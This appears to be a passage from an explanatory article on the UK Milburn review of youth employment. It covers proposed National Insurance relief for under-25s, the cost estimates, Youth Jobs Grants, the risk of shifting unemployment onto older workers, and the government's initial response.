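If the threshold rose in equal steps, the saving would start at £150 in the first year, the same as under the CBI's plan. At the full £750 each, relief for two million workers would cost about £1.5bn a year. *NIC cuts ‘obvious’ move to make hiring young people affordable* (Weller, 2026) puts the saving for hospitality at £170m a year, or £750 each for about 227,000 people. Pub operators told Weller that lower employment costs would make a "massive difference" to recruitment. EconoTimes' *UK Review Proposes Gradual National Insurance Relief for Young Workers* (2026) notes that the review itself doesn't estimate the cost or the number of jobs.

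Milburn considered a quicker, wider cut but decided it would not be "the best use" of several billion pounds. Starting with hospitality and retail fits the evidence from Hungary, where only the less productive firms hired more people after a tax cut. It fits Sunak's concern less well, because AI can do little of the work in a pub, and graduates applying to law and accountancy firms would have to wait until the change spread to other sectors. Even then, it would remove only a fifth of the £3,750 gap.

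Milburn's grants are worth more for a single hire. Employers can already get a £3,000 Youth Jobs Grant for taking on some young people who claim benefits. He would extend it to anyone aged 16 to 24 who has been out of work and education for six months, whether or not they claim benefits. Firms with fewer than 50 staff would get another £2,000, and employers could get a further £2,000 for recruits who face substantial barriers to work. A small firm could receive £7,000 for one such recruit, nearly twice a year's employer National Insurance on a £30,000 salary. Grants pay only for new recruits, but under Britain's earlier Youth Contract, many subsidised recruits would have found the same job anyway.

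Employers told Milburn that other costs mattered too. Small hospitality firms said the shrinking gap between the youth and adult minimum wage made them less willing to take on beginners. He called the effect "heavily contested" and asked the Low Pay Commission, which advises on the rates, to keep considering it when deciding how fast to raise pay for 18- to 20-year-olds.

The accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg warned before publication that a cut for under-25s might move unemployment onto older workers without reducing it, as Ingham reported. An employer choosing between two equal candidates, aged 24 and 25, would have a reason to hire the younger one. But the difference in cost would be at most £750, which is small compared with differences in experience. In the best evidence from abroad, Hungarian firms that took on more subsidised older workers didn't hire fewer people of other ages, and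 Swedish firms with many subsidised young workers grew. The risk is probably greater for a full exemption, which would make a 25-year-old on £30,000 cost £3,750 more than a 24-year-old on the same salary.

For IFS, Xu (2026), in *Milburn Review of Young People and Work*, called the overall package ambitious and broad but "not without challenges".

The government accepted much of the review on the day it appeared. McFadden (2026), in *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review*, backed a legal guarantee that every young person will have a route into education, training or work, and agreed that local services should deliver the support. In its written reply, *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions agreed with the review's core principles and promised a White Paper in 2027, with legislation to follow. The reply doesn't mention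 National Insurance.

LBC radio asked Burnham about the tax the next day. He said he would consider the evidence and whether a change was affordable, as part of wider Budget decisions, but added, "I can't give you a firm commitment today," EconoTimes reported. Once ministers have settled the details of any policy that follows from the review, the OBR will estimate its effects.
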